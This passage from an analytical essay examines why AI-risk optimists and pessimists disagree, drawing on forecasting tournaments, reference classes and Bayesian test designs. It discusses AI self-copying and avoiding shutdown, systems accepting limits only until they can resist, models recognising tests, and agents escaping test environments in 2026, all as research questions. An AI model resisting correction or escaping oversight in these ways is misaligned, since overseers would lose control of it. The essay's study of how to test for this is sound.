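The participants and organisers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the risk. Most of those they chose would have an answer by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts for six of them. Each "risk" column shows the chance of catastrophe that people would expect if the answer were yes and if it were no.

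| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
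| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Lethal technologies advance | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The two groups would be moved most by different events, and both would be strongly influenced by people they already trusted. The answer to the question about copying and shutdown would do the most to bring the groups together, because sceptics said that a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to shrink the disagreement between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. One reader of the study also found the question unclear about whether an AI system could avoid shutdown by renting computers from several companies or would have to break into secure ones, which is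 far harder.

The mathematics row shows that even a surprising event can do little to settle a dispute. Both groups thought this event was unlikely by 2030, but neither expected to change its view of the risk much if the event happened.

Part of the problem is that someone very confident can't expect to change their mind much, whatever question the organisers choose. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, since otherwise they could predict which way it would move. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of it rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

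Rosenberg and colleagues do not estimate how much of the remaining disagreement comes from general outlook, but the outlooks they describe differ largely in their choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out when humans arrived.

Each group also put the burden of proof on the other. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. The sceptics' list then gives a 3% chance of extinction and the other list gives a 3% chance of survival, so multiplying the steps favours whichever group wrote the list.

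### Who forecast AI better

If one camp had clearly been better at predicting AI, outsiders could give its view of the risk more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, where it recruited the sceptics for its later project. But the scores cover everyone in the tournament, so they are little help in judging the 22 people in that project.

| What AI achieved | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
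| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results alone favours the experts' picture of that progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they all reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so the true figure is probably much nearer to the ratio from a single result.

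Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy did not correlate significantly with their view of long-term risk. Many of those questions had nothing to do with AI, which weakens this evidence. Still, knowing how fast AI will improve is different from knowing what it will do to people, and nobody has a track record of predicting its effects on people.

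### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* looks for the source of the disagreement without bringing the two sides together. The study used language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. It then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other. For each pair, it looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the others went away.

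| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists thus disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values or current facts. The study sums up the dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists see AI as something its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures exceed what anyone foresaw. This dispute is close to the question of whether AI's makers will keep the advantages they have and chimpanzees lacked.

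The guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and people don't always state their real reasons. The study's categories can also hide disputes over reference classes. In one example, LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. They disagree about whether the historical pattern applies to AI. The study classifies this disagreement as factual, but both men could agree on every fact about past technologies and still disagree about whether the pattern applies.

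If most of the disagreement is about causes, though, better ways of handling evidence should help. People have suggested or already use several.

### Weighting several classes

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, suggested in 2013 that forecasters should use several reference classes and give each a weight. People do this when they choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city by combining online reviews, a friend's advice and their own liking for Asian food. They can then adjust the result for something they know about the particular case. For example, if they have just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, the usual evidence is little help in predicting which meal they will enjoy.

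Muehlhauser called this *model combination*, and distinguished it from averaging. A standard way of averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is right and uses evidence to identify it. Suppose one reference class implies that oversight fails 10% of the time and another implies 50%. If oversight then fails in 30 of 100 trials, the standard method favours the 50% class by about 1,260 to 1, although 50% is clearly wrong. A method that allows mixtures would give an estimate near 30%. The difference matters for AI because the staff comparison could be right about ordinary work and the chimpanzee comparison right about open conflict.

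The history of computer chips shows why the adjustment is important. Processor speeds grew exponentially for decades, then growth slowed sharply around 2004. Nobody could have predicted the slowdown from the trend alone. Engineers had described a cause in 1974. Current leaks through a transistor that is meant to be off, and this leakage doesn't shrink along with the transistor. In 2001 the industry's planning report warned of a barrier that could arrive as early as 2003, but later editions still included speed targets that were far too high until 2007. Engineers who understood the cause knew what might go wrong but not exactly when, and the same may be true of AI.

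Combining reference classes prevents anyone from relying on a single favourite, but people can still disagree about the weights. A pessimist can give the rise of humans nine-tenths of the weight and an optimist one-tenth. One reader suggested choosing the list of classes before stating the problem, as someone might choose ten experts before deciding what to ask them. That would at least stop people from picking classes to get the answer they want.

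### Choosing features and cases blind

Before looking at how any cases ended, the two sides could write down which features of a case they think matter, such as whether the weaker party could inspect the stronger one, and whether each feature makes control easier or harder. Similarly, medical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't choose whichever result looks best afterwards.

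This can't be done properly with famous cases such as the chimpanzees, because anyone listing relevant features today already knows how those cases turned out. The same problem applies to the features in the table comparing AI with its source cases. The procedure requires cases that neither side has studied.

People who don't know what the comparison is for could choose the cases. For example, historians could list every ruler in a given region and period who kept an armed guard, without knowing that anyone wanted to compare the guards with AI. Other people could rate how much more capable the guards were than their ruler, and a third group could record whether the ruler's limits held. The list would include the guards who stayed loyal, whom people leave out when they cite only the Mamluks.

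Of these procedures, this one deals best with selection on the outcome, and it would be fairly cheap. Its weakness is that chroniclers wrote more about coups than about quiet decades, so even a blind search of the archive gives a biased count. It also can't produce cases with a gap in capability as large as the one people worry about.

### Leaving cases out

With a list of several hundred cases, researchers could run a stricter test. They could use half the cases to work out which features predict that the weaker party stays in control, then check whether those features also predict the outcomes in the other half. If having allies predicted control and the size of the capability gap didn't, optimists would have evidence for a claim they now make without it.

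The test is impossible with the handful of comparisons people usually cite. Take five source cases with known outcomes and ten yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with those outcomes. Each feature has a 1 in 16 chance of lining up perfectly with the outcomes, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

Anyone who looks through enough features has about an even chance of finding one that fits all five cases by coincidence. Testing that feature on cases left out of the search would expose the coincidence, but with only five cases, hardly any can be left out.

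A feature that passes the test among human institutions may still not matter for AI. Correctly predicting the cases left out shows that a pattern holds across cases of the same kind, but the dispute is about whether AI is of that kind.

### Making the comparisons compete

The remaining procedure avoids that problem by testing AI itself. Each side works out what its comparison implies about systems that researchers can test soon, and both commit to their predictions before the test. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) proposes that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on negotiated bets of this kind, and keep scorecards so that losers can't quietly forget the bets.

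Researchers could test the same overseer on increasingly capable models and record how often the models stay within the overseer's limits, both on jobs like those they were trained on and on unfamiliar ones.

- People who rely on chimpanzees think that the capability gap largely decides the outcome. They should expect the limits to fail more and more often on both kinds of job.
- People who rely on staff and experts think that it matters more whether the overseer has a good test that the agent can't tamper with. If she does, they should expect the limits to hold on both kinds of job as the gap grows.
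- People who rely on evolution think that training produces aims that fit only the conditions of training. They should expect the limits to hold on familiar jobs and to fail more often on unfamiliar ones.

Few people would treat these predictions as certain, so each side also has to say how likely it thinks each result is. The figures here are invented:

| Result as the gap grows | If chimpanzees are the best guide | If staff are | If evolution is |
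| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits fail more often on both kinds of job | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Limits hold on both | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Limits hold on familiar jobs only | 25% | 25% | 55% |

Now suppose the limits hold on both kinds of job. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier confidence in each comparison by the likelihood in that row, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 100%. Someone who began with equal confidence in all three comparisons would finish with 16% on chimpanzees, 63% on staff and 21% on evolution.

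People in the dispute don't begin with equal confidence, however. Say that a pessimist starts with 60% on chimpanzees, 15% on staff and 25% on evolution, while an optimist swaps the first two figures. For the pessimist, the confidence in staff after one result is

(0.15 × 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.23 ≈ 39%

The table shows what happens if independent tests keep giving the same result:

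| Results so far | Pessimist's confidence in staff | Optimist's confidence in staff | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
| One | 39% | 83% | 44 points |
| Two | 70% | 94% | 24 points |
| Three | 89% | 98% | 9 points |

After one result, both people have changed their views a lot but are almost as far apart as before. By the third result, they nearly agree. Two people can therefore respond sensibly to a good test and still seem deadlocked, which an observer might mistake for stubbornness or a failure of the evidence. This is a reason to plan several tests, which would have to use different tasks and models because repeating nearly the same experiment would add very little.

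Agreeing on the likelihoods would probably be harder than running the tests. Supporters of each comparison should write its column, because their opponents might give it predictions it doesn't imply. But supporters have a reason to hedge, since if they assign a probability of one third to each of three results, no result can prove them wrong, and they learn nothing from the test. A pessimist could fairly object that the comparison with chimpanzees shows what happens when the gap in capability is very wide and implies nothing about a narrow one.

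*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between consciousness researchers, notes that some theories yield a prediction only with extra assumptions, so their supporters hold it with little confidence. Looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also lead to a test that isn't central to any of them. A failed prediction may then count only against the extra assumptions, not the theory. In the AI case, the sides could reduce this risk by stating their assumptions in advance, including how wide a gap in capability they think is wide enough.

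### When a system can resist correction

A worse weakness is that the procedure can't distinguish the staff comparison from the view that AI systems will accept limits only until they can resist them. Rob Bensinger's general, who gets one new soldier a day, behaves this way. Tests on current systems should give the same results under either view, so running more of them wouldn't show which is right.

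Suppose a forecaster puts 30% on each of the three comparisons and 10% on this fourth view, which gives every test result the same likelihood as the staff comparison does. After one test in which the limits hold on both kinds of job, confidence in staff rises from 30% to 52%, and confidence in the fourth view rises from 10% to 17%. If good results continue, confidence in the other two comparisons falls toward zero, and the forecaster ends up at 75% on staff and 25% on the fourth view. The tests can't lower the 25% any further, because they never change the 3 to 1 ratio between the two views that the forecaster started with.

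A near-term bet can therefore be fair, and both sides can honour it, without settling the most important part of the dispute. A long run of successful oversight wouldn't prove the optimists' view that it will continue, and it wouldn't confirm the pessimists' view either, since it doesn't favour that view over the optimists'.

Only evidence that is more likely under one view than the other would help. Researchers can give a model what looks like a real chance to escape correction and see whether the model takes it, but a capable model may recognise the test. They can look inside the model for signs that it distinguishes between times when people could stop it and times when they couldn't. They can also study systems that can already resist control a little. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 are informative for this reason, although they seem to have been trying to finish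 their tasks, and their developers could still shut them down.
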